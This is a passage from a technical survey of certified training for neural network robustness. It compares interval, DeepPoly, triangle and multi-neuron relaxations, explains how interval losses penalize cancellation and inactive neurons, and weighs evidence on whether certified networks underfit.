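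| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | not settled |

IBP handles monotone functions because of the two-ReLU step that also solved the three-point task at a fixed radius. In general form, a step that rises from 0 to β between x = p and x = q is

step(x) = β − ReLU(β − (β/(q − p)) · ReLU(x − p)).

On any interval [l, u], IBP gives exactly [step(l), step(u)]. We can build any increasing function made of straight pieces by adding one step for each piece. Take a function that rises from 0 to 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, then from 3 to 4 between x = 1 and x = 2. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, IBP gives [1.5, 3] for the first step and [0, 0.5] for the second. These add up to [1.5, 3.5], which is the true range because every step is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end. The more obvious network for this function, 3x − 2·ReLU(x − 1), gives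 [0.5, 4.5].

IBP cannot give exact bounds for a convex function that falls and then rises, but DeepPoly can, depending on the network. Baader and colleagues analyze versions of DeepPoly that always use the same lower line for an unstable ReLU. If that line is 0, the bounds for |x| are exact for the earlier network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but not for −x + 2·ReLU(x). In the second network, DeepPoly replaces the ReLU with 0, which leaves −x, so the lower bound on [−1, 1] is −1. The triangle relaxation uses both lower lines, 0 and x, at once. The output is then at least −x and at least x, so the lower bound is 0, which is correct.

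The triangle relaxation is therefore precise for many more networks. We can write a convex function with k bends as a linear function plus one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 2^k networks (1,024 for ten bends). The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, while DeepPoly with its lower line fixed at 0 is precise for only one.

The results for convex functions also hold for concave functions, including the score 1 − |x| from the three-point task. For this score, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of exactly 1 − r within radius r of the middle point. It therefore certifies this network on all three points at every radius below 1, which IBP cannot do for any network.

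Functions that bend both ways are harder because their networks subtract some ReLUs from others. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but the triangle relaxation gives [−0.5, 0.5] for x between −1 and 1, because at x = 0 it allows either copy to be up to 0.5 while the other is 0. A multi-neuron relaxation can include the constraint that the copies are equal, which gives exactly 0. A relaxation that treats a whole hidden layer jointly gives exact bounds for every network with one hidden layer. Such networks can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable.

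### The larger of two numbers

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails on a function that needs only one ReLU:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

The function's exact range on a box is easy to find. The function never decreases when either input grows, so we only need its values at the lowest and highest corners. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the range is [0, 1].

IBP gives [0, 1] for y and [0, 1] for the ReLU, and so [0, 2] for the sum. The triangle relaxation uses the fact that x − y lies between −1 and 1, which gives

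ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, and so max(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this bound is 3/2. The ReLU's true value there is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to ½.

We can fix the error on this square with a different network that caps the output at 1. If it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − max(x, y)), even IBP gives exactly [0, 1]. But on the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and ½, IBP still gives an upper bound of 1, twice the true maximum. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max gives exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation. They assume that such a network exists and derive a contradiction in four steps.

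1. **Zoom in on the diagonal.** A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. If the square is small enough, this also holds for the bounds that the relaxation computes.
2. **Absorb the ReLUs that never switch.** Each of them is either zero or linear on the square, so we can merge it into the weights of other layers.
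3. **Collapse the remaining layers.** The other ReLUs all switch where z = x − y is 0. A weighted sum of such ReLUs can be rewritten with just one. For example, 3·ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(−z) equals −2z + 5·ReLU(z). A ReLU applied to an expression of this kind can be rewritten in the same way. Each replacement computes the same function, with triangle bounds at least as tight as before. Repeating this leaves a network of the form b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y).
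4. **Compare it with max.** The only network of this form that computes max is y + ReLU(x − y). On a square with sides of length s, its triangle bound is too high by s/2. The original network's bounds are no tighter, so they cannot be exact.

Salman and colleagues found a limit, the single-neuron barrier, on relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. The theorem extends this barrier from particular networks to functions. Every network that computes max loses precision under these relaxations.

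However, the proof only guarantees an error on some small square whose size depends on the network, and a larger network may have only tiny errors. The universal approximation theorem implies that even IBP errors can be made arbitrarily small, so the new theorem rules out perfect bounds for max but still allows very good ones.

### Treating neurons jointly

One additional constraint makes the upper bound for max exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses a relaxation that bounds a ReLU's output in terms of all the inputs to its layer. For max on the unit square, those inputs are x − y and y. The relaxation includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because x and y are at most 1. Adding y to both sides gives max(x, y) ≤ 1. The same argument covers the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and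 1, by taking the maximum of the first two, then comparing it with the third, and so on.

k-ReLU, an earlier method, groups up to k unstable neurons together with their own inputs. The network for max has only one unstable neuron on this square, so k-ReLU is no tighter there than the triangle relaxation and still gives 3/2.

Even the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer is not exact for every network. For each layer, this relaxation takes the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of the layer's inputs and outputs. Mao and colleagues show how it fails on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

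u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

The true minimum of f is 1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − (u₁ + u₂) is at least 1. If either is zero, its term in f already equals 1.

The relaxation cannot prove this. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). A convex set that contains both points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), although no input produces it. The function f equals 0 at the midpoint, so the relaxation's lower bound on f is at most 0. The later layers cannot exclude this point, because their constraints involve only their own inputs and outputs. If the network returned f − ½ as a classification score, it would always be at least ½, but the relaxation could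 not prove that it is positive.

Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output weights by a large constant enlarges the error, but this doesn't affect certification because it enlarges the true margin by the same factor. Their result about relative error is more informative. They prove that for any factor T, some network has a computed output range at least T times as wide as its true range. The network in the proof is almost constant on the points that the first layer can reach but varies widely on the false points between them.

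Treating several layers jointly does not solve the problem in general, even if the relaxation covers 90% of a network's layers at a time. The counterexample is a network like the one above, with layers that only copy their input inserted between its two parts. With enough of these layers, no joint constraint connects the two parts. If the relaxation covers 90% of the layers, over 90% of the network's layers must be copying layers. The theorem therefore applies to very artificial networks and does not estimate the error on a network like CNN7. Only a relaxation that covers all layers at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original verification problem.

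These failures belong to particular networks, and the same function may have another network that is easy to bound. The proof of the large-error theorem contains an example with a single input, which in its simplest form is

f(x) = 2·|ReLU(x + 1) − 1| + 2·|ReLU(x) − ½|, for x between −1 and 1.

Its true minimum is 1, but the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0. On this interval, the same function equals

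1 + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(x − ½),

and for this network even IBP gives the correct minimum of 1. Here, rewriting the network helps more than replacing the crudest relaxation with the tightest layer-by-layer one.

### Two ways to restore exact bounds

Mao and colleagues prove that rewriting can always make the layer-by-layer relaxation exact on a given input region. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y on that region, they add two ReLUs at the end of the network:

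m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves every real output unchanged, since all of them lie between m and n. The difference between the two ReLUs is always between 0 and n − m. The joint relaxation keeps this constraint, so the new bounds are exactly m and n. However, building the network requires knowing m and n, which the verifier is supposed to find. Mao and colleagues accept that this is not a practical method and present it as a result about what networks can express.

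They contrast it with the impossibility result for max and conclude that multi-neuron relaxations preserve the full expressive power of ReLU networks, while single-neuron ones do not. This comparison is not quite fair. The impossibility result requires one network to have exact bounds on every box, whereas the rewritten network needs them only on one region chosen in advance. On a single region, IBP can do equally well if we put the two ReLUs one after the other:

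n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

IBP bounds for this expression always stay within [m, n], however loose the bounds on y are. The function max is better evidence for the advantage of joint relaxations. Its network has one hidden layer, so treating that layer jointly gives exact bounds on every box. No network for max achieves this with the triangle relaxation.

The other remedy is to divide the input region into pieces. The layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece if the set of possible values remains convex after every layer. In the example with u₁ and u₂, splitting on whether each of the two first-layer neurons is on or off gives four pieces. This removes the false point (1, 1), and the lowest of the four bounds is the true minimum of 1.

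Branch and bound already splits the problem into pieces this way, usually with single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron one. For a network that computes the largest of d numbers, they count 2^(d−1) pieces with a single-neuron relaxation (512 for ten numbers) and one with the layer-by-layer relaxation.

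The saving in robustness verification may be much smaller. The count of 512 assumes that the verifier needs the exact range, but a robustness proof can stop as soon as the bound is on the right side of zero. For example, the triangle bound of 1.5 is enough to prove, without any split, that the larger coordinate of a point in the unit square is below 1.6. Joint relaxations also take more computation on each piece, and Mao and colleagues leave designing a fast algorithm to future work.

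### How much of the gap could this explain?

How much tighter relaxations help verification depends on how many proofs are missing. Branch and bound can overcome the single-neuron barrier by splitting. For max, one split on the sign of x − y makes the function linear on each side and eliminates the error. The barrier can still cause timeouts, but for the best certified network in CTBENCH at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even a perfect relaxation would close less than a tenth of the gap. Better relaxations could help more at 2/255, where more proofs are missing.

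The limits could matter more during training, because running branch and bound on every image at every step would be far too slow. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations would make more functions available to a network of the same size, if the optimization problems could be solved. Mao and colleagues suggest going further and training with multi-neuron relaxations, which researchers already use to verify certified networks but not to train them. Neither group tested its suggestion. Their theorems also set a much higher standard than a classifier has to meet. A classifier only needs the right sign for its score differences on boxes of one fixed size around real images.

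In practice, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks at large radii. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations at radius 0.3. Certified accuracy was 86.8% with IBP, 70.2% with CROWN, and 83.7% with a relaxation provably tighter than IBP on every network. They prove that, with a perfect optimizer, this last relaxation could not do worse than IBP. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimize, because it jumps or has many local optima. CROWN, for example, switches between lower lines depending on a neuron's input interval. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, its lower bound drops from 1 to 0 as the parameter w rises past zero. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training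 with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this explanation by averaging gradients over small random changes to the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly training then reached 59.34% certified accuracy, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP on the same architecture. At 8/255, on a smaller network, DeepPoly training reached only 25.25%, against 29.12% for plain IBP.

Balauca and colleagues think that certification at 8/255 requires stronger regularization than DeepPoly provides, possibly because a larger radius makes many more neurons unstable. When they started DeepPoly training from the IBP-trained weights, it raised certified accuracy slightly, from 29.12% to 29.25%. The architecture could therefore represent a better network than the one DeepPoly training had found from its usual start. So the shortfall at 8/255 probably comes from the training process rather than the limits of the relaxation.

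## How do interval losses use up a network's capacity?

Training on interval bounds penalizes a network whenever the effects of its weights cancel out, even when this makes the network more robust. Networks use cancellation to build many features from the same neurons, so the penalty rules out functions that a network of the same size could otherwise compute. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, this restriction probably accounts for much of the certified accuracy that plain IBP training loses. The evidence is weaker at 8/255, where losses with a smaller penalty have barely raised certified accuracy.

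### The penalty on cancellation

IBP computes the radius of a linear layer's output as |W|r, so a negative weight widens the interval as much as a positive one. A network that copies an input x into two neurons and then subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0, so its true output radius is 0. But if x can vary by ε, IBP gives each copy a radius of ε and adds the radii to get 2ε. If the network adds the copies instead, the output is 2x, and the true radius and the IBP radius are both 2ε.

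Subtraction does not loosen IBP's bounds if the two quantities share no inputs. The difference between two pixels, x₁ − x₄, has a true radius of 2ε, and IBP gives the same. But suppose one neuron computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃, another computes x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is still x₁ − x₄, but IBP gives it a radius of 3ε + 3ε = 6ε. The network could avoid this looser bound by computing x₁ − x₄ directly in the first layer, but that would take an extra neuron, whereas the two sums may already be there for other features.

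The IBP loss penalizes this imprecision. Müller and colleagues point out that it depends on the score difference between each wrong class and the correct class at the centre of the box, plus the IBP radius of that difference. Training can therefore lower the loss by classifying better or by shrinking the radius, and these two aims often conflict. Müller and colleagues measured the conflict on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by comparing the gradient of each training loss with the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy on clean images. The cosine similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with a box one twentieth of the full radius, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

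The penalty also grows faster than the perturbation radius. In trained networks, most neurons receive negative inputs and are off. A small box leaves them off, but a larger one includes inputs that turn some of them on, and those neurons then pass some of the uncertainty to the next layer. Müller and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the input radius. This is consistent with interval training reducing clean accuracy more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

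### When interval bounds are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues worked out the theory in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They began with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. With two layers and an input radius of ε for every pixel, the true output radii are the row sums of

|W₂W₁| ε, whereas IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| ε.

Terms of opposite sign can cancel in the true radius but not in the IBP radius, because IBP takes absolute values before adding the terms. Propagation tightness is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 0 when the network subtracts two copies of x, 1 when it adds them, and ⅓ for the overlapping sums. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the tightness, so training cannot raise it just by making the weights smaller.

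IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, all routes between them have the same sign. A route runs through one hidden neuron, and its sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some networks with negative weights.

If no weight is zero, the condition implies that in any two rows and two columns of the matrix W₂W₁, three of the signs determine the fourth. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix are then free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. In an image classifier, any two class scores must therefore either move in the same direction in response to every pixel or move in opposite directions in response to every pixel. For example, the "cat" and "dog" scores could not both rise when one pixel gets brighter but move in opposite directions when another does.

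If zero weights give each class its own hidden neurons, no neuron feeds two classes with conflicting signs, and IBP can be exact for any pattern of signs. But the classes then no longer share features, so the network needs more neurons for the same task. The sign rule therefore limits what a network can do with a given number of neurons, but this limit disappears when the network is large enough, which is consistent with the universal approximation theorem for interval bounds.

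In a ReLU network, tightness varies from image to image. Mao, Müller and colleagues measure it for very small boxes, in which each neuron stays either on or off and the network is linear. Neurons that are off contribute to neither radius. For a small network on MNIST, this local estimate differed from the exact tightness by at most about 0.5% up to a perturbation radius of 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

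### Tightness before training

Networks start out with very loose interval bounds. Suppose a two-layer linear network has d hidden neurons and random weights. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, so its typical size grows only with the square root of d. The IBP version adds up d absolute values, so it grows in proportion to d. The tightness is therefore about

√(π / 2d),

or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. With ReLUs, about half of the neurons are off, which raises the tightness by a factor of about √2.

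Depth loosens the bounds much further. In a linear network whose hidden layers all have at least 500 neurons, every two layers multiply the tightness by at most 0.056. After six layers, the tightness is below 0.0002, so the IBP radius is more than 5,000 times the true one.

Choosing smaller starting weights makes training more stable but does not solve this problem. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated how fast IBP intervals widen in an untrained network. With a common initialization, the width grows by a factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, and this factor reaches 45 in the largest layer they used. They scaled the initial weights to keep the average width constant from layer to layer. But smaller weights shrink the true radius just as much as the IBP radius, so the ratio between them stays the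 same.

### What training does to tightness

IBP training removes most of the cancellation. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove a limited version of this for deep linear networks. To first order, a small gradient step that lowers the part of the loss due to the perturbation cannot lower tightness. They assume that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that changing the weights affects the true radii much less than the IBP radii. Real networks need not satisfy these assumptions, so the measurements are more convincing than the proof.

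The table shows their results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT combines adversarial search with bounds tighter than intervals, and IBP-R adds a mild interval penalty to adversarial training. Accuracies are in percent, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
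| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

The IBP radius is about a thousand times the true radius for the adversarially trained network at 2/255, but only 25% larger than the true radius for the IBP-trained network. At 8/255, IBP training leaves almost no cancellation, so nearly all the active routes from a pixel to a score have the same sign.

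At both radii, clean accuracy falls with each increase in tightness. Certified accuracy at 2/255 is highest for IBP-R, whose interval bounds are 30 times too wide, but at 8/255 the two methods with tightness above 0.9 do best. SABR and IBP have similar tightness at 8/255 but differ by six points in clean accuracy, so tightness does not fully account for the clean accuracy lost to interval training.

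CTBENCH shows a similar pattern in a more uniform comparison. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that ranking the certified methods by certified accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the large radii, tightness was much higher for all the networks and had no clear relation to certified accuracy. Networks with nearly the same tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Each comparison covers only a few training methods, which differ in more than tightness, so even the exact reversal at small radii is only suggestive.

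A more controlled experiment shows that the training loss causes high tightness and that robustness doesn't require it. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained SABR networks with many perturbation radii and box sizes. Tightness depended mainly on the absolute size of the box that the loss propagated, and much less on the radius at which the network had to be robust. Shrinking the box at a fixed radius of 2/255 lowered tightness and at first raised both clean and certified accuracy. This is why mixed losses such as SABR and MTL-IBP can recover some of the lost accuracy.

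### Inactive neurons

Interval training can also shrink its bounds by switching neurons off. If the whole interval entering a ReLU is below zero, the output is 0 and has no width, whereas a neuron that is always on passes the full width to the next layer. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training pushes networks towards inactive neurons for this reason. They warn that too many inactive neurons waste capacity and block learning, since an inactive ReLU has zero gradient and is hard to switch on again.

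Their experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 support this. When they added batch normalization, which recentres each neuron's inputs around zero, to every layer of CNN7, certified accuracy under IBP rose from 30.6% to 33.0%. Their new initialization and two temporary penalties raised it further to 34.4%. One penalty discourages an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. Without it, certified accuracy fell to 33.3% and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. With a shorter training schedule, however, the penalty made almost no difference to certified accuracy.

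Müller and colleagues also found that IBP training leaves fewer neurons active. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an average clean image activated 26% of the neurons in their IBP network, 36% in their SABR network and 37% in their adversarially trained one. The SABR network was more accurate than the IBP network, so these figures fit the idea that IBP wastes capacity by making neurons inactive.

CTBENCH shows that a network with fewer active neurons can be more accurate. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks activated fewer neurons than the IBP network but had higher clean and certified accuracy. TAPS's certified accuracy was 0.26 points higher than IBP's. At radius 0.3, both methods kept more neurons active than IBP did. Mao and colleagues suggest that what matters is the ability to keep as many neurons active as the task requires. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial methods activated more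 neurons at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did.

The share of active neurons is a poor measure of wasted capacity. Mao and colleagues counted the neurons that are active on a clean image, and even their normally trained CIFAR-10 network averaged only 36%. A low share could mean that many neurons are dead for all images, or that the network uses different neurons for different kinds of image. Only a count over the whole dataset could distinguish these cases.

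### Unstable neurons

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose a different explanation for the lower accuracy of certified training, based on the number of unstable neurons. This explanation suits relaxations such as the triangle, which lose precision only at unstable neurons. But IBP also loses precision in the linear layers. In the example with overlapping sums, which has no ReLU, the interval is three times too wide.

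CTBENCH shows how large this second source of error can be. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in two ways. Counting the neurons that switched under 50 random perturbations gives an underestimate, and counting those that IBP could not prove stable gives an overestimate. The last two columns show the share of test images certified with IBP alone and with a complete verifier. All figures are in percent.

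| Training method | Unstable neurons, low estimate | Unstable neurons, high estimate | Certified by IBP | Certified by complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 64.41 |

On average, at least 96% of the neurons in the MTL-IBP network are stable, but IBP certifies fewer than 1% of images. A complete verifier certifies more images for this network than for any of the others. So at this radius, a network can be provably robust even if its interval bounds are too loose to show it.

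Having few unstable neurons still makes verification easier. Müller and colleagues found that IBP could not prove stability for 65.5% of the neurons in an adversarially trained network on the same task, although loose interval bounds inflate that figure. But among the four certified networks in the table, certified accuracy rises with the number of unstable neurons. Training that removes the last few unstable neurons seems to lose more in accuracy than it gains in proofs.

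### Wider and deeper networks

If interval training uses up capacity, a larger network should help. Mao, Müller and colleagues give a theoretical reason why extra width should help. Suppose a linear network compresses a very high-dimensional input into a layer of k neurons and then reconstructs it. If the data occupy only k dimensions, the network can reconstruct every data point exactly. Boxes are harder to reconstruct because perturbations can move points outside the region that the data occupy. For a random k-dimensional region, the true output radius averages about √(2k/π) times the input radius, and the IBP radius averages about 2k/π times the input radius. With k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. If the layer is as wide as the input, the network can copy every coordinate, so neither radius grows.

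Small networks benefit most from extra width. In a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, widening each layer from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at radius 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, while tightness fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.80. Müller and colleagues also found that the penalty harms narrower networks more.

CNN7 benefits much less from added width. Doubling its width raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR gained 0.8 points, but IBP lost 0.2. (Mao, Müller and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting, which overlooks this loss.) The gains are small compared with the seven-to-eight-point gaps to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, although Mao, Müller and colleagues note that gains of this size match several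 years of progress in training methods.

Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255 and found that certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose. They conclude that the deeper networks suffer from stronger regularization. But widening the networks kept raising training accuracy up to 16 times the standard width, though by less and less.

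### The capacity a network has and the capacity it can use

The result on depth must come from a failure of training, not a lack of capacity. After a ReLU, all values are at least zero, so another layer can copy them and apply a second ReLU without changing the values or their intervals. A 13-layer network with wide enough layers could therefore reproduce any seven-layer network, including its IBP bounds and loss, so the best achievable loss cannot get worse with depth. A likely reason for the failure is that deeper networks start with much looser bounds, and training removes so much cancellation that it also removes useful features.

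Changing the loss while keeping the architecture fixed tests more directly whether the loss limits a network. Switching CNN7 from IBP to MTL-IBP raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.4 points at radius 2/255, so the network already had capacity that IBP training left unused. In experiments by Mao, Müller and colleagues, doubling the width under the IBP loss gained only 0.3 points. At this radius, then, the loss limits an IBP-trained CNN7 far more than its size does.

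The same test is inconclusive at 8/255. MTL-IBP raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points over IBP, but certified accuracy by only 0.13 points, which is within the variation between training runs. CNN7 may be close to the highest certified accuracy it can reach at this radius, or a new loss might raise it further. CNN7 can be much more accurate when trained adversarially, but that doesn't show that any network of this size can be that accurate and also provably robust. Test accuracy alone also can't show whether a certified network lacks usable capacity or generalizes badly. That requires comparing it with the network's accuracy on the training images.

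## Do certified networks underfit while adversarially trained ones overfit?

The answer is mostly yes on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training can produce networks that withstand attack on nearly all their training images but on far fewer new ones. The best certified networks probably misclassify more than a third of their training images. The contrast is weaker at smaller radii, where certified networks overfit too.

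A network underfits if it does badly even on its training images, and it overfits if it does much better on them than on new images. Its generalization gap is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. A network can do both, for example by classifying 70% of its training images correctly but only 55% of new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WideResNet with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They cut the size of the weight updates tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. Rice and colleagues named this fall robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%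 over the same period, so the overfitting was not visible in that measure.

Accuracy under attack also fell from its peak on other datasets, by about seven points on both SVHN and CIFAR-100 and by about 23 points on ImageNet, where the results were much noisier. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the weak, single-step attack used in training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

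The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Plain PGD training then reached 57.7% accuracy under attack, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better. The TRADES figure also came from a network saved before the end of training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point without using test images. On a smaller, 18-layer network, this gave 53.1%, close to the 53.3% peak.

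When training ran to the end, neither penalties on large weights nor training on partly masked or blended images did better than early stopping. More data helped most. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, together with early stopping, raised the smaller network's accuracy under attack to 59.8%. Wider networks also reached higher peaks, but their accuracy still fell afterwards.

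*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that it is more severe at 8/255 than at 2/255. Even when accuracy does not fall late in training, the generalization gap can be very large. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, whose network reached almost 100% accuracy under attack on its training images but did much worse on test images.

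Overfitting lowers the test accuracy of adversarially trained networks, which narrows their lead over certified networks. It may explain why the PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH scored almost six points lower under attack at 8/255 than De Palma's. The difference is about the size we would expect from overfitting, but that is only circumstantial evidence.

### How well IBP-trained networks fit

We have little direct evidence about how well IBP-trained networks fit their training images, because papers on certified training usually report only test accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfit strongly. To correct this, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty) and adjusted its strength until training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

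The penalty's effect on plain IBP training depended on the task. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty tested raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, but one five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%. On TinyImageNet, the penalty raised certified accuracy from 19.04% to 19.82%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even the weakest penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%. These are small differences between single training runs, but they suggest mild overfitting in the first two cases and none at 8/255.

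The 8/255 networks in CTBENCH appear to underfit badly. The MTL-IBP network has a clean test accuracy of 54.28%, so if its training accuracy is roughly the same, as Mao and colleagues intended, it must misclassify well over a third of its training images. The L1 penalty could partly explain its underfitting, but the plain IBP network did best without any penalty and had an even lower clean test accuracy of 48.51%.

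At 2/255, IBP training seems to produce both underfitting and overfitting. In experiments by Mao, Müller and colleagues, extra width kept improving certified accuracy on the training images, so the standard-width network had not fitted all of them. But CNN7 gained little on test images from extra width, so most of the improvement in fit may not carry over to new images.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

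Better measurements exist for SortNet and other 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs never change by more than their inputs do. These networks do not use IBP bounds, so findings about them may not apply to IBP-trained networks.

Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The generalization gap in clean accuracy was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 points without it. Adding these gaps to the clean test accuracies gives training accuracies of about 57.5% and 69.0%. Both versions underfit, because they misclassify at least 31% of their unperturbed training images.

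Removing dropout also made overfitting worse. The network fitted its training images much better, but its certified accuracy on test images fell from 39.72% to 37.44%. For the version with dropout, however, generalization is not the main obstacle. Even if it did as well on new images as on its training images, its certified accuracy could not exceed 57.5%. The best RobustBench network adversarially trained without extra data does slightly better than that, with 58.09% accuracy under attack.

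Researchers disagree about whether certified networks underfit because they lack capacity. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, write that the leading Lipschitz methods are more prone to underfitting than overfitting. They added large dense layers to the end of existing networks and trained on filtered, generated images as well as real ones. Together these changes raised certified accuracy by up to 8.5 points.

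Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested capacity by trying to make 1-Lipschitz networks overfit. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (random crops, flips and masking), a fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images for perturbations of Euclidean (ℓ2) length up to 1, about seven times the usual ℓ2 test radius of 36/255. It did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data.

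The two findings are compatible because Prach and Lampert used an unusual training procedure that left out the standard augmentation. Augmentation gives the network many more variants of each image to fit. In another of their experiments, on images reduced to 16 dimensions, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images without augmentation but only 64% with it. A network can therefore underfit with standard training even though it is large enough to memorize the original images.

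Prach and Lampert also proved that a robust classifier can need far more data than an ordinary one. In their example, every coordinate of an input except the last is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is tiny, but its sign always gives the label. An ordinary classifier can just read that sign, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. With 23 coordinates there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A robust classifier can only guess on the rest. This result applies to both adversarial and certified training, so it helps explain why both generalize badly, but not why certified accuracy is lower.

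### Training on generated images

If a shortage of data were holding certified networks back, more images should help. Altstidl and colleagues tested this with up to 10 million images generated by a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They trained four Lipschitz-constrained architectures: SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet for ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255. The ℓ2 limit is much stricter on the attacker, because a change of that length spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values shifts each by only about two thirds of a brightness level.

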